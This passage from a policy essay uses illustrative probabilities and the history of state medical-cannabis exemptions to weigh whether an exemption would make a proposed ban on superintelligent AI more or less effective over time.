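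Suppose a ban without an exemption has a 10% chance of passing and, if it passes, an 80% chance of holding for as long as necessary. The chance that it does both is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. If an exemption raises the chance of passing to 25%, the ban with the exemption is the better bet as long as its chance of holding once passed is above 32%, because 0.25 × 0.32 is also 8%. On these invented figures, an exemption could cut the chance of holding by more than half and still be worthwhile.

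In the earlier example of leaks, the ban with 100 exempt projects had a 36% chance of working and would meet this test. With 150 projects, its chance was 28% and it would fail. The result also depends on how much the exemption helps the ban to pass. If the exemption raises the chance of passing only to 12%, the ban needs a 67% chance of holding. If the chance of passing rises to 40%, a 20% chance of holding is enough.

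The longer a ban has to last, the more time an exemption has to weaken it. Suppose that a ban without an exemption has an 80% chance of lasting ten years, and that its yearly risk of failure stays the same after that. For a ban with an exemption, the table compares the required chance of lasting with the record of the eight states that exempted cannabis patients between 1996 and 2000.

| Years the ban must last | Chance of holding without an exemption | Chance needed with an exemption | Early states whose cannabis ban lasted longer |
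|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 32% | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| 15 | 72% | 29% | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| 16 | 70% | 28% | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| 17 | 68% | 27% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 1 of 8 (13%) |

If an AI ban eroded on the same schedule, the exemption would be worth granting only if the ban had to last no more than 16 years. Bans tended to end sooner in the states that exempted patients later. Of the ten that did so from 2010 to 2014, only New Hampshire still had its ban after 12 years. But these comparisons attribute every repeal to the exemption, and rising national support for legalization would probably have ended many of the bans anyway.

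The same point holds if failure is equally likely every year. A ban with an 80% chance of lasting ten years has about a 2.2% chance of failing in any one year. An exemption could raise that yearly chance to as much as 10.8% and still be worthwhile over ten years, but over 50 years the limit is 4.0%, because the exemption helps the ban pass only once and adds risk every year. Sanders and Casar want their ban on superintelligence to be permanent, so on this reasoning even a small added risk, if it never went away, would eventually outweigh the better chance of passing.

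This assumes that a ban is worthless unless it lasts the full time. Suppose instead that every year of delay is equally valuable, and that a ban with a medical exemption would last 16 years, about the average for the early cannabis states that legalized. If it had a 25% chance of passing, it would provide an average of 4 years of delay. A ban without an exemption that was certain to last 30 years but had only a 10% chance of passing would provide an average of 3, and would have to last more than 40 years to provide more delay than the ban with an exemption. Measuring bans by their average delay makes sense if researchers would use each year to learn how to control AI. If developers would resume where they had stopped, 16 years of prohibition would postpone the danger without reducing it, and the chance of lasting the full time would be the better measure.
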